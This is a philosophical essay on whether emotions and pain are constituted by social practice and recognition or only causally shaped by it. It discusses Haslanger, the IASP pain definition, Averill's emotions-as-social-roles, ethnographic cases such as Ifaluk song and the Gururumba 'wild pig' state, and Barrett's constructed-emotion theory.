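# Whether emotion and pain are constituted by social practice and recognition

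## What it would mean for a feeling to be constituted by social practice

Philosophers, psychologists and pain clinicians disagree about how far emotions and pains depend on other people. On one view, anger, fear and toothache are states of the individual organism, while culture names these states, teaches people when to show them, and affects how strong they are. On the other view, shared concepts, rules or recognition are part of what an emotion or a pain is, so a creature without any of these might have sensations but lack anger or, on some versions, even pain.

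Eickers and Prinz (2026), in *Social Construction of Emotions 3.0*, compare the history of the argument about emotion to a pendulum. Charles Darwin's book on emotional expression (1872) and the theories of William James and Carl Lange in the following decade tied emotions to biology and to innate bodily responses. By the middle of the twentieth century, researchers who compared cultures mostly stressed differences, and from the late 1960s Paul Ekman argued that all humans share six basic emotions. The argument about pain has centred on the definition from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which health workers and researchers use worldwide. An IASP task force revised it in 2020.

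### A burned hand and an insult

A cook burns a hand on a hot pan handle. A manager tells a clerk in front of colleagues that the clerk's work is worthless. In each case, several things might be socially constructed, and arguments about construction often shift from one to another.

The cook's word "pain" comes from a language, and the cook had to learn how to apply it. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges in a note that people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences. Kitchen custom may determine whether the cook yells or keeps working. Social facts also help cause the pain, since somebody set the pace of the shift, and a frightened or calm colleague may make the burn hurt more or less. Another IASP note allows for this kind of social influence. The hurting itself remains once the word, the display, the causes and the intensity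 are set aside.

Social facts play a larger part in the clerk's case. Rank affects who shows anger. Eickers and Prinz cite research in which displays of anger were more common among low-status people in America and among high-status people in Japan. Ekman called norms about what to show "display rules". The sociologist Arlie Hochschild also described "feeling rules", norms about what a person should feel, how intensely and for how long. The cause of the clerk's anger is entirely social, because without rank and shared standards of respect the manager's remark would not be an insult. It does not follow that the anger is social in the same way, because social facts can have effects that are not themselves social facts. For example, a defendant's heart may race on hearing a prison sentence read out.

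### Causal and constitutive construction

The philosopher Sally Haslanger drew the relevant distinction in 2003, in two definitions that *The Relevance of Causal Social Construction* (Marques 2017) quotes in full. Social factors *causally* construct a thing as an F when they play a significant role in its having the features that make it count as an F. They *constitutively* construct it as an F when nobody could define an F without mentioning social factors. Haslanger illustrates causal construction with the view of some feminists that a long history of norms about food and exercise produced differences in height and strength between the sexes. If they are right, those differences have a social cause, but they are still differences in bone and muscle. By contrast, a man's being a husband consists in his being married, rather than being an effect of it.

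Pober (2018), in *What Emotions Really Are (In the Theory of Constructed Emotions)*, distinguishes properties constituted by a thing's own makeup from properties constituted by something outside it. Gold is gold because its atoms have 79 protons, which is a fact about the gold itself. Pober is an uncle because he has a brother who has a son, and both of them are outside his body. His example of a fragile glass shows how constitution differs from causal history. A factory gave the glass its microstructure, but the fragility consists in the microstructure, and the factory only explains how the glass came to have it.

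Being an uncle depends on other people, but that is broader than depending on a social practice. A social practice is a pattern of conduct that members of a group learn, expect of one another and correct by shared rules. Another of Pober's examples, the driving licence, comes closer to depending on a practice. A piece of plastic stamped by an official becomes a licence because an agency gave the official that job and because the police and nearly everyone else treat licences as mattering. Eickers and Prinz observe that even people who think emotions are innate could accept that anger and shame are social by definition. Anger like the clerk's may well need a second person, as an uncle by blood needs a niece or nephew, without needing anyone to share a rule.

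Scholars disagree about how many theorists of emotion make the constitutive claim. Eickers and Prinz describe constructionists about emotion as generally causal constructionists. Carvalho and Ferreira (2023), in *Emotions and social construction*, instead read the leading constructionists of the 1980s as holding that "he is angry" is true only in virtue of facts that include social ones. They also consider an objection from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought that people construct ideas and classifications, but that it makes no literal sense to say they construct an emotion. Carvalho and Ferreira answer that Hacking probably had an inner state in mind. If an emotion were more like the role of a teacher, the emotion itself, as well as the word for it, could exist within a social setting. They add that a theory that claims only social influence doesn't need to be called constructionism,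 since any theory can admit such influence. That seems right, and the constitutive claim, unlike the claim of influence, would change which creatures can be angry or in pain.

### The removal test

We can apply this distinction by imagining that the practice is gone but the organism is unchanged, and asking whether the state remains. Marques reports a contrast of this kind from the philosopher Esa Díaz-León. If marriage were banned, there would be no more husbands, although every former husband would have the same body. But a person removed from all social interaction could still have the same weight.

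The pain researcher Rolf-Detlef Treede applied something close to the test when he asked rhetorically whether a person alone on a desert island could not experience pain. Raja and colleagues quote the question in explaining why most of the task force wanted social factors in the notes rather than the definition. Another argument was that social context also influences vision and hearing. The island test is weaker than it looks because a castaway has already learned a language and been taught in childhood what counts as pain. A defender of the social view can therefore reply that the castaway brought the social practice along.

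Pober's treatment of emotion suggests how to handle this. Suppose that being angry requires a person to apply a concept of anger that they learned from others. Once they have learned it, the concept is in their brain and they can apply it alone. The other people are then part of the anger's history, as the factory is part of the glass's history. Anyone who claims that other people help constitute the anger has to hold either that they must play a part now, as they do with licences, or that the social past is itself part of what the anger is.

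The second option calls for a stricter test, in which we imagine that the body is exactly as it is but the practice never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) gives the example of a watch that had always been on a heath. An object with all the inner workings of a watch could, however improbably, exist without a maker. Marques denies that such an object would be an artefact, because on her view function and cultural role make artefacts what they are.

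Both sides of that disagreement accept the same facts about cogs and springs but differ over what "watch" means. The test therefore gives a result only after someone defines the state. The clerk's anger survives the abolition of every rank in the office if "anger" means a hot, unpleasant readiness to hit back, but not if it means a position from which the clerk may demand an apology. Either side can therefore win by choosing the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, claims that a trait is specific to one culture often depend more on this sort of choice than on what anyone has observed.

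To be more than trivially true, a social account has to show that what people already call anger depends on a practice, much as water turned out to be H2O. Landlords and presidents, two of the examples in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinds of Social Construction* (2014), obviously exist only in a social setting, but people would be surprised to be told the same of anger and pain.

Eickers and Prinz argue that culture shapes the body itself. Airlines train flight attendants to smile, mourners learn to wail in set ways, and repeated responses become what they call somatic habits. Keeping the clerk's body the same therefore also keeps the results of that training, so a state that survives the removal of the social practice may still owe a great deal to culture.

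### Why influence does not settle the matter

Much of the evidence in this dispute is evidence of social influence, which is easy to find. Kõiv (2019), in *Causal Social Construction*, gives two personal examples. Kõiv is 1.78 metres tall, partly because of a diet that a society shaped. Kõiv also has 32 teeth, and would have starved before growing them without industrially produced food, yet nobody thinks the number of a person's teeth is a social construction. Kõiv therefore requires a claim of social causation to say which other social arrangement would have produced a different result. Meeting this requirement makes a claim worth testing, but it is still a claim about what causes a feeling rather than what constitutes it.

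Social influence also cannot decide between the two views for another reason. Marques argues that every actual kind that social factors constitute also has social causes, because people had to set up the relevant institution and might have set up a different one. If so, both camps should expect emotions and pains to vary with social conditions, and finding such variation would not favour either view. Finding uniformity would not refute the constitutive view either, since a practice might exist in every society. More informative cases include creatures that have the bodily states but do not share in the practice, and people who share in the practice but lack the usual bodily states.

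### Three senses of recognition

Some social accounts give the decisive role to recognition, a word with several senses. It can mean identifying someone, as when one recognises a friend in the street, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition*. Political philosophers usually mean something more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* distinguishes identifying something, which is only taking it for what it is, from recognising a person, which involves valuing that person positively and treating them as having a certain standing, for instance as a free and equal agent. "Acknowledgement" lies somewhere between the two. Some philosophers speak of acknowledging only norms, values and insights, while others speak of acknowledging persons.

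Three senses of recognition matter for pains and emotions. The first is *detecting* a state, as when a nurse sees a cook's clenched jaw and concludes that the cook's hand hurts. The second is *acknowledging a state's claim* on others, as when the nurse accepts that the pain calls for treatment. The third is *conferring a status*, where accepting that something has a status helps give it that status. On the philosopher John Searle's account, a gathering is a cocktail party partly because people think it is one, and certain pieces of paper are money because a community accepts them as money. His general formula is "X counts as Y in C", where C is the context.

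Detecting or acknowledging a pain presupposes that the pain already exists, so only conferral could bring one into being. Someone who holds that recognition constitutes pain therefore has to show that taking the cook to be in pain is like accepting a banknote and unlike spotting a friend. It is not enough to show that being believed comforts patients, or that others owe them belief. The clerk's case may involve all three kinds of recognition. Colleagues may notice the anger, the manager may apologise for causing it, and the office may come to treat the clerk as the wronged party. Being the wronged party seems to be a status that others can confer, but it is much less clear that being angry is.

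The IASP also addresses recognition in its notes, which state that others should respect a person's report of pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner point out in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that one can respect a report without accepting or believing it. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted, made a related complaint that the older definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is in pain.

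### Affect, interoception and nociception

Both camps need words for bodily processes that fall short of an emotion or a pain. *Interoception* is the brain's sensing and modelling of the state of the body. *Affect* is basic feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, calm or aroused, before it counts as any particular emotion. In Pober's example of how the two connect, a bad feeling may be a person's only sign of a rise in heart rate and blood pressure. In the first seconds after the insult, the clerk may feel only an unpleasant agitation that could become anger, shame or fear. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that the agitation becomes one of these emotions when the brain applies a learned emotion concept to it.

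*Nociception* is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli. It begins when the heat excites nerve endings in the cook's hand, and it can occur without pain. Raja and colleagues say that the two are different phenomena and that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. Whether pain can occur without nociception is less settled. The IASP recognises "nociplastic" pain, in which doctors find no clear evidence that actual or threatened tissue damage, or disease in the nerves concerned, explains the pain. Cohen and colleagues argue that nociception is necessary for pain though not sufficient, but their claim depends on widening the term to include parts of the immune system.

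The constitutive claim is about how nociception becomes pain and how affect becomes anger. It is therefore compatible with the fact that the reflex to pull back a burned hand does not depend on social practice.

### What hangs on the answer

If anger requires a learned concept, an infant or a dog may have affect but not anger. Barrett accepts something like this, and writes that anger does not exist from a growling dog's perspective. Pober's dog hides under the desk and trembles during fireworks, and he treats the theory's denial of its fear as a fault. In its notes on pain, the IASP allows that a human or animal that cannot communicate may still feel pain, which a constitutive theory would have to explain or reject.

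The question matters more immediately to patients whom nobody believes. The task force gave priority to the person who has the experience. Cohen and colleagues would let the clinician's findings decide whether a patient's distress is pain, while still respecting the distress. Under both positions, a clinician can miss a pain that is there. If pain existed only where others conferred it, a patient whom everyone disbelieved would have no pain to miss, and proponents of a recognition theory of pain have to avoid that result or defend it.

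Machines can take part in some of the social practice around emotion and pain, but they have no physiology. If anger and pain are states of an organism, a machine does not acquire them by talking fluently about them. If they consist entirely of social practice, a competent participant might have them without a body. Barrett's account and that of Eickers and Prinz fall between these positions. Both count bodily states among the components of an emotion, so a machine that had mastered only the practice would still lack that component.

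## Emotions as social roles

In the 1980s several psychologists and philosophers argued that emotions are thoroughly social. James Averill, an American psychologist trained in the physiology of emotion, developed this view most fully. In 1980 he proposed that an emotion is a "transitory social role", a part that society has largely written and that a person plays for a while.

Averill (2017), in *The Social Construction of Emotion*, recalls that grief led him to see emotions as social roles. He first separated grief, a biological reaction to loss, from mourning, which custom prescribes. He gave up the separation because customary practices can feel as compelling to mourners as any instinct, and he doubted that anyone could tell biological weeping from customary weeping. This is a good reason to study grief and mourning together but a weaker reason to think they are the same, since people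 often cannot tell the causes of their own reactions apart.

### Entering and leaving a role

Averill calls an emotion a syndrome, meaning a set of responses that tend to occur together. Grief can include crying, refusing to cry, not eating and neglecting one's duties, and no single response has to be present. Averill holds that social beliefs and rules mostly tie these responses together, as physiology ties together the symptoms of a disease. He says that no class of components is essential, but Eickers and Prinz find that his account requires both the person's appraisal of the situation and the person's sense of undergoing the emotion instead of choosing it. Both are matters of interpretation, whereas his account treats a racing heart as optional.

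Calling the syndrome a role raises the question of who may play it. Averill compares emotional roles to the office of judge. A man with a delusion might follow every rule of judicial conduct and sincerely believe he was a judge, but he would not be one, because nobody had given him the office. Emotional roles also have entry requirements, though looser ones. Averill says adults rarely accept an adolescent's infatuation as true love because the adolescent cannot take on the obligations of an adult lover. People who enter a role get privileges, such as a mourner's leave from work, along with restrictions and duties. There are also rules for leaving a role. If a widower starts dating very soon after the funeral, others may doubt that his grief was genuine. Averill later preferred the word "transitional", because people enter and leave a role that itself lasts.

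The clerk whose manager called their work worthless fits this account well. Averill listed the rules that Americans follow in anger, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* reproduces several of them. Under these rules, the clerk has a right, perhaps even a duty, to be angry, because the manager did wrong on purpose. The clerk should direct the anger at the manager, not at a passing intern. The anger should aim to correct the wrong, stay in proportion to the insult, and end within hours or days. If the clerk does nothing, colleagues may wonder whether the anger was sincere. Averill adds that targets of anger most often ask what they did wrong, and seldom how the anger feels. If the anger was justified, an apology usually ends it.

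Averill also holds that the rules of an emotion constitute it, rather than merely governing something that would exist without them. Without the rules of English grammar, he argues, there would be no English to speak well or badly, and without the rules of anger there would be only "inarticulate rage reactions" or some other socially constructed emotion. So Carvalho and Ferreira have the better reading, at least of Averill.

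The comparison with the judge supports less than Averill needs. Suppose that everyone in the office sides with the manager. The clerk's anger then has no legitimacy, but the clerk would naturally be described as angry without good reason, whereas a judge whom nobody appointed is not a judge. Averill's legal example raises the same problem. A jury can reduce a charge of murder to manslaughter, a "crime of passion", if it finds adequate provocation. If it finds none, it will convict the defendant of murder, though its members may still believe that the defendant was furious. The jury confers only the status of *excusable* anger. Averill therefore has to rely on the comparison with grammar, which works only if the rage that would remain without the rules does not count as anger.

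Averill's account is more convincing about whose anger others accept, although he said little about this himself. Eickers and Prinz point out that a Black woman's outburst may meet resistance, while a white woman's seems to call for immediate redress. In Averill's terms, the entry requirements for the role differ with the person's identity.

### Why people say that emotions overcome them

Angry people feel seized by anger, which is odd if anger is a role. Averill argues that they misinterpret their anger, but that the mistake is useful. Society forbids people to hurt one another deliberately, but also expects them to stand up for themselves. Someone "overcome" by anger can meet the second norm while denying responsibility for breaking the first. A manslaughter verdict upholds both norms, since the killing is still a crime, but a lesser one than murder.

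Averill traces the idea that emotions are passive to the Greek word *pathē*, which covered anything that a person or thing underwent, including an axe's blow to a piece of wood. He thinks the idea then shaped science, because people who regarded emotions as involuntary found it natural to link them with the "involuntary" nervous system. This history could explain why people would believe that emotions are passive even if they were not, but it does not show that the belief is false. Eickers and Prinz mention envy of a friend and boredom at a lecture, which come against a person's wishes but give the person little excuse. They conclude that emotions lie on a continuum between the passive and the active, which fits such cases better than Averill's view that the passivity is an illusion.

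Averill says that the theory applies least to reflex-like reactions, such as fright at suddenly losing one's footing or lashing out at a source of pain, and to diffuse states such as undirected anxiety. But he does not accept that fear of falling is therefore the model for all fear. He notes that a few centuries ago, a European who showed no fear of God risked condemnation or even execution, and there is no generally accepted account of a basic fear that underlies both fear of God and fear of falling.

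### Vocabulary and moral order

The philosopher Rom Harré, who edited *The Social Construction of Emotions* (1986), asked what conditions must hold, by local rules of usage, before people can properly apply an emotion word. For "angry" in English, he listed a certain agitation, the thought that one has suffered an injustice, and a tendency to respond strongly. Other words, such as "lonely" and "proud", require no obvious bodily disturbance. If emotions are whatever meets these conditions, and the conditions vary between languages, then different peoples and periods may have quite different emotions.

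Harré added that the rules of usage belong to a local moral order, a community's shared sense of what people owe and deserve. He and Robert Finlay-Jones described *accidie*, a medieval emotion of boredom, dejection or disgust at one's religious duties. It was a sin even to feel it. People still get bored and dejected, but Harré and Finlay-Jones held that accidie disappeared because the моral order that defined it no longer exists.

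Accidie passes the removal test about as clearly as any emotion could, since nobody can be disgusted at failing in a religious duty where no such duty exists. It is less clear what disappeared when accidie did. A monk who dreaded evening prayer and an office worker who dreads Monday might feel much the same, though only the monk counts as a sinner. Whether they have the same emotion depends on the definition, as it did with the clerk's anger. Harré counts two emotions because he includes the moral meaning, while someone who defines emotions by feeling alone would count one.

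Claire Armon-Jones, a philosopher who contributed to the same volume, distinguished a strong and a weak version of the claim. The strong thesis is that all emotions are socially constituted, including those that seem natural. The weak thesis is that some emotions are socially constituted, and it allows for a limited number of natural ones. Averill exempts reflex-like fright, which puts him close to the weak thesis, although he thinks that most emotions with everyday names are social.

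Armon-Jones also held that emotions serve to uphold a society's norms. By feeling guilt about cheating and envy of the successful, people learn the approved attitudes towards cheating and success. But people also take pleasure in spraying graffiti, or pride in hurting others, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armon-Jones replied that such people learned these emotions from a smaller group with its own norms. The reply is plausible for gangs, but if applied without limit it would protect the theory from any counterexample, because almost every feeling suits the norms of some group.

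### Ifaluk and the Ilongot

Constructionists drew much of their evidence from anthropologists. In the late 1970s, Catherine Lutz lived on Ifaluk, a small atoll in the western Pacific, where people often spoke of *song*, which she translated as "justifiable anger". The islanders had other words for irritability during illness and frustration at bad luck, but only *song* carried moral approval. It was the proper response when someone failed to share food or broke a taboo, and the offender was supposed to become afraid. Lutz once smiled at a small girl who was dancing and pulling faces, and a woman told Lutz to stop smiling because the girl would think she was not *song*.

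The woman corrected an emotion by a shared rule, the kind of practice Averill and Harré had in mind. But a critic can say that *song* is simply anger the community endorses, like "righteous indignation" in English. This reading is more plausible because Ifaluk has other words for angry states. Mallon and Stich's *The Odd Couple* argues that much of the dispute over whether emotions are local or universal comes from unstated disagreements about how words get their meaning and reference.

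Lutz's other famous word, *fago*, is harder to match. She translated it as "compassion/love/sadness" and held that no single Western emotion corresponds to it. The islanders felt it for people who were ill, needy or about to leave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructionists who argue from such words assume that people experience all the emotions they have words for, and no others. This is doubtful, because one word might cover several feelings that the islanders could tell apart, just as English speakers use "uncle" for both a mother's brother and an aunt's husband but know that the relations are different. Lutz's stronger evidence is that the islanders treated illness, need and departure alike and expected the same care in each case, which concerns conduct more than vocabulary.

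Michelle Rosaldo worked in the late 1960s and again in 1974 among the Ilongot of northern Luzon in the Philippines, who had practiced headhunting until recently. Their word *liget* covered the envy of a man outdone by others, the energy people put into gardening and hunting, and the violence of a headhunting raid. Too much *liget* led to chaos, but a person with none would get nothing done. English speakers tend to treat anger as a disturbance, whereas the Ilongot valued *liget* when people gave it direction. Rosaldo called emotions "embodied thoughts", as Eickers and Prinz note, and did not regard this difference as a matter of labels added to feelings.

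The strongest challenge to the idea that *liget* is alien to outsiders came from Michelle Rosaldo's husband and fellow fieldworker, Renato Rosaldo. Older Ilongot men had told him that rage in bereavement drove them to take heads, and that throwing away the head let them throw away the anger. For years he found this too simple and looked for a deeper explanation. After Michelle fell to her death during fieldwork in 1981, he felt rage within his own grief and concluded that the men had meant what they said. He had never joined a raid and had no wish to, so his experience suggests that the rage of the bereaved does not depend on the Ilongot practice, although the expectation that a killing would relieve it does. This is one man's report, and he had spent years learning the Ilongot way of talking about loss, which may have taught him to notice the rage.

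### Being a wild pig

Averill's best-known case comes from the Gururumba, a gardening people in the highlands of New Guinea. They keep pigs, and occasionally one runs wild until the villagers tame it again. According to a book passage quoted in *Being a wild pig :)* (2009), a person can go wild too, and will become violent, loot and steal, but seldom do much harm. The Gururumba believed the condition was caused by a ghost's bite. The anthropologist Philip Newman, who described it in 1964, found that it affected men between about 25 and 35, when marriage brought heavy debts and obligations. Villagers could treat a wild man with a ceremony involving a smoking fire. Afterwards he returned to ordinary life, and people pressed him less hard for what he owed.

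Averill sees this as a role with entry requirements, a script, privileges and an exit, and he thinks Western anger works in a similar way. The philosopher Paul Griffiths took the comparison further in 1997. *Griffiths chapter 6, "The Social Construction of Emotion"*, a set of lecture notes on his book, explains his idea of a "disclaimed action", which a person does for a purpose but which both the person and the community treat as something that happened to them. Griffiths called such states "socially sustained pretenses". His modern example, which Andrea Scarantino discusses in *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, was "going postal", in which a frustrated person follows a script familiar from news reports and fiction.

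The pretence need not be conscious. Griffiths cites patients who have had their brain hemispheres surgically disconnected. When one hemisphere prompts an action, these patients may confidently give a reason unrelated to the real cause. A Gururumba man might likewise believe that the ghost caused his behaviour when the real cause was his debts.

Griffiths's reading explains several things that the ghost does not: why the condition strikes indebted young men, why they do so little real damage, and why everyone needs a story in which the man is not to blame. But the false part of the episode is the man's belief about its cause, and nothing in Newman's observations shows that he is calm underneath. A man with debts he cannot pay may well be desperate, and having a script for acting on his desperation does not make it a sham. The reading succeeds as an account of why the Gururumba disown the behaviour,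 but as an account of the whole state it explains away the man's feelings.

The lecture notes also describe a rival "reinforcement" model, in which people learn a response because others reward it, and the response becomes as automatic as a driver's handling of an intersection. If so, the wild man is not pretending. Both models predict that the behaviour will occur where it is rewarded. To tell them apart, one would need to know whether a man in the middle of an episode could stop if the rewards ceased, and Newman's observations cannot show this.

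Griffiths's word "pretence" raises a further problem for constructionists. The notes class such emotions with the emperor's new clothes, and also with nations and laws. But nations and laws survive when everybody knows that people made them, while people stop believing in the emperor's clothes once a child says he is naked. The wild pig state looks more like the clothes, because creditors who stopped believing in the ghost would have less reason to be lenient. If anger were also like this, learning Averill's theory should weaken it, but it is hard to believe that his readers stopped getting angry.

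Griffiths applied the idea to only some emotions. He classed some instances of anger as affect programmes, which are inherited response mechanisms, and thought other instances of what people call anger belonged to different categories. Scarantino adds that Griffiths probably never meant to divide emotions neatly into three natural kinds, and no longer thinks in those terms.

### Language, and the loss of a label

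Harré and Averill both treated language as central to how emotions are constructed. Averill mentions art, music and ritual as other tools, but calls language fundamental. A role with rules for entering it also seems to require someone who can state those rules, or at least grasp them. Carvalho and Ferreira describe an alternative from Griffiths and Scarantino, who treat emotions as skilful ways of engaging with the world that don't require concepts. For example, an antelope that meets a lion perceives its surroundings in terms of ways to escape, without needing a word for fear.

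Social influence on emotion may also work through more than language. Children pick up a family's ways of sulking or comforting long before they can describe them. Some other primates also have local traditions, and if these include ways of calming a companion or showing aggression, then groups can shape emotional conduct without any vocabulary. A constructionist can accept this by giving practices the role that Harré gave to words, but the resulting claim is harder to distinguish from the claim everyone accepts, that social practices causally influence emotion.

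By the 2020s few philosophers of emotion called themselves social constructionists, although many studied the social side of emotion. Carvalho and Ferreira think the label lost its purpose. People usually call something a social construction to show that it only seems inevitable. That was worth doing in the 1980s, just after Ekman and others had made universal emotions the leading view. Now even researchers who believe in basic emotions accept a good deal of cultural variation, so there is little need to make that point.

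Newer theories cover much of the same subject matter but do not define emotions as social roles. Griffiths and Scarantino treat an emotion as a signal or a strategic move towards someone else, and they study the scripts, places and objects that support it, such as confessionals, stadiums, prayer beads and Prozac. In their account, these things shape an emotion but are not part of its definition. Carvalho and Ferreira consider this approach more productive, and it may be, but that does not refute Averill's claim that the rules of anger help make it anger. A theory that leaves the rules out of the definition disagrees with Averill without showing that he is wrong. Eickers and Prinz returned to the social-role label in 2026 with an account centred on the body.

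## Emotions as social reality, on the model of money

Averill compared an angry person to a judge, who holds an office only because other people conferred it. Lisa Feldman Barrett similarly compares emotions to money and garden plants, but on her account the status comes from an act of categorisation in somebody's brain. She calls her view the theory of constructed emotion, formerly the conceptual act theory. According to Pober, it had gained so much support by 2018 that Joseph LeDoux, once a leading proponent of affect programmes, had abandoned the idea of such programmes.

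Barrett's *Emotions Are Real* (2012) begins with a stalemate over whether emotions are real. Neuroscientists had found separate brain circuits for freezing, fleeing and attacking, and many took these circuits as proof that fear is real. But a threatened rat may do any of these things, so it is unclear which circuit is the fear circuit. Other researchers had concluded that only affect can be measured and that emotions are illusions. Barrett proposed asking how emotions *become* real, and took her answer from John Searle.

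### Flowers, weeds and banknotes

A dandelion exists whether or not anyone is looking at it, but nothing in its molecules makes it a flower or a weed. It can be a flower in a bouquet, and even a rose bush is a weed in a vegetable patch. Searle's rule, "X counts as Y in C", describes such cases. The rose bush is X, "weed" is the status Y, and the vegetable patch is the context C. The status gives a plant functions it doesn't have simply as a plant. People pull up weeds and look after flowers, and a dandelion given by a five-year-old means something different from one a gardener has pulled up and handed over.

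In *Social reality*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett applies the rule to a dollar bill, whose purchasing power does not come from the paper itself. She words the rule there as "X becomes Y in C". Searle's "counts as" is the safer wording, since paper doesn't change when people accept it as money, though a person does change when they get angry.

When Barrett applies Searle's rule to emotions, X is a set of bodily changes and sensations, together with what the person sees and hears. Y is an emotion, such as anger. C is what she calls a situated conceptualisation, in which the brain makes sense of X using knowledge of an emotion that it has assembled from past experience to suit the present situation. This changes Searle's rule considerably, because the context that makes a racing heart into anger is an event in one person's brain, rather than a whole economy as it is for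 money.

The categorising is fast and automatic, and Barrett suggests that it may take about 150 milliseconds. In her view, the concept helps shape the sensations while the emotion is forming, rather than labelling a bodily reaction that has already finished. Words help people learn the concepts, but a person doesn't have to think of a word to have the emotion, so her theory depends less on vocabulary than Harré's did.

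### The insult, step by step

The insulted clerk's blood pressure rises, their heart speeds up and they feel bad. According to Barrett, none of this is anger yet.

The clerk's brain has also learned about anger from earlier life, perhaps from quarrels with a sibling, scenes in films, and a parent who said "you're angry because she took your toy". The manager's remark was public and undeserved, like many of those earlier wrongs, so the brain uses this knowledge to interpret what is happening in the body. The rise in blood pressure now counts as feeling offended. Barrett uses this example to illustrate the rule, but without the office setting.

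As anger, the clerk's bodily change has functions that it would not have by itself and that a blood pressure reading alone would not reveal. It is about the manager's remark, and it prepares the clerk to answer back. The clerk can also say "I'm angry", which tells the others what the flushed face means, blames the manager, and puts pressure on the manager to apologise or explain.

If the context C changes, the emotion changes too. Suppose the clerk is on probation, and their brain draws on memories of losing a job. The same quickened heartbeat may then count as a feeling of threat, and the clerk may try to placate the manager. Barrett holds that if a culture has another category for the same combination of events, the episode belongs to that category, so someone who grew up on Ifaluk might instead experience *song*.

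Colleagues go through a similar process when they look at the clerk. One may see the clerk's tight smile as anger and another as embarrassment. Barrett says neither reading is objectively right, because no measurement could settle the matter without relying on a human perceiver. We can only ask which reading better fits the culture's norms for such a situation.

### Why the concept is part of the anger

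Barrett writes that knowledge of emotion categories constitutes emotions rather than causing them mechanistically. Similarly, for a dandelion to be a weed is for people to treat it as one. The gardener's idea of a weed does not act on the plant as weedkiller would. Likewise, anger is the bodily change as the brain has categorised it, not a further thing that the concept of anger sets off.

Barrett (2014), in *The Conceptual Act Theory*, contrasts this with theories on which a person first judges a situation to be threatening and that judgement then causes fear. On her view, to experience the situation as threatening is to be afraid. Likewise, she writes that culture "does not cause emotion", because emotions are performances of culture.

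The comparison with weeds covers only part of what the concept does. Activating a concept is also an event in the brain, and Barrett thinks it alters the heartbeat and prepares the muscles, which are ordinary causal effects. If people in an experiment learned a new emotion concept and then felt differently, the result would support only this causal part of the theory.

### No concept, no anger

The argument so far has involved only one brain. Barrett brings in other people through collective intentionality, Searle's term for a group's shared acceptance that something has a status or function. She argues that an emotion's functions work only if a group accepts them. The clerk can blame the manager by saying "I'm angry" only if the manager also knows what anger is and how people are expected to respond to it.

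People can share categories without agreeing about every case. Two neighbours may both distinguish weeds from flowers, though one pulls up Queen Anne's lace as a weed and the other waters it as a flower. People can also agree without being aware of it. Barrett compares this to a recession, which may be evident in people's spending before they realise there is one.

She concludes that people with no concept of anger are never angry, even unknowingly, even if they scowl, feel offended and have a rise in blood pressure. She says the same of dogs and young infants, though an adult may perceive either as angry.

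Barrett's comparison with a recession works against this conclusion. An economy can go through a recession when nobody in the country has the concept, and historians can identify recessions that happened before anyone had the word. If anger were like that, people could be angry without the concept of anger. Barrett needs anger to be like money, which does depend on acceptance. That is plausible for the power to blame someone or demand an apology, but less plausible for a readiness to hit back, which a person could have whatever anyone else accepted.

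It is also hard to see what observation could count against the conclusion. Barrett says the theory would be false if an emotional episode could arise without conceptual knowledge. But if an episode is emotional only because somebody applies a concept to it, no such episode could occur. She says, for instance, that the question "is a freezing rat afraid?" has no scientific answer until someone specifies a perspective. From a human observer's perspective the rat may be afraid, but from its own it is not, because it has no concept of fear. No behavior a researcher observed in the rat could refute that.

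Barrett offers another test, and this one could refute her theory. The theory would fail if each emotion had its own inherited brain circuit with a counterpart in other animals. Evidence about bodily and brain signatures is therefore relevant, but finding no such circuits at all would not establish the constitutive claim, because emotions might lack dedicated circuits and still not require a shared concept.

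### What follows for pain

Barrett mentions pain only in passing in *Emotions Are Real*. In one of her illustrations, a viewer might see either fury or pain in a face until another picture changes the impression. This example concerns how people perceive pain in someone else, and it would work equally well if pain itself did not depend on concepts.

Under Searle's rule, the nociception that the hot handle sets off in the cook's burned hand would count as pain. Some functions of being in pain depend on a group's acceptance, such as excusing the cook from the rest of the shift. But hurting does not seem to be a function that a group could confer by agreement. Barrett also allows that a dog without emotion concepts has affect, which can be unpleasant. If the hurt of a burn is a form of affect, her argument about anger does not extend to it.

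Barrett holds that all mental states, including seeing, involve making sense of sensory input with knowledge from the past. Pain would then involve categorisation too, but that would not make it depend on social practice, because a brain can categorise without taking part in one. A dog that has been stung, for example, may learn by itself to treat buzzing things as dangerous. Applying the money model to pain would require showing that the relevant categories come from other people and that pain could not exist without those categories.

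### Portnoy and his therapist

Barrett discusses a patient who describes an unpleasant episode as anger while his therapist perceives sadness. She says that both emotions exist, one for each of them, and that neither is more real. Pober's first objection uses a similar case, in which a patient called Portnoy tells his therapist about his latest episode of fear and the therapist replies that he is really angry. Pober thinks it obvious that at least one of them is wrong. On Barrett's theory, however, Portnoy is afraid relative to himself and angry relative to his therapist, and with enough observers he could have as many emotions at once as there are emotion concepts. Pober adds that on the philosopher Bennett Helm's view, positive and negative emotions contradict each other much as opposite beliefs do. If Helm is right, it is incoherent to say that Portnoy is afraid relative to one person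 and happy relative to another.

Barrett partly answers this in a footnote. She writes that, strictly speaking, the two people are not categorising the same thing, because the patient senses his own body and the therapist does not. This removes both the contradiction and the disagreement, even though a therapist who says "you're angry" is making a claim about Portnoy that Portnoy can deny.

Pober's second objection is that Barrett's theory doesn't allow people to be wrong about their own emotions. If Portnoy, red in the face, shouts "I am not angry!", everyone else can see that he is. But if his emotion is whatever he categorises himself as having, it seems he can't be wrong about it. Barrett could reply that the categorising is unconscious, so what Portnoy says about himself may differ from what his brain has done. That would explain how his denial could be false, but the categorisation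 itself still couldn't be mistaken. A brain can be wrong when it categorises a shape as a bee, because there may be no bee. But as Pober points out, nothing counts as an emotion on Barrett's theory until the categorising has happened.

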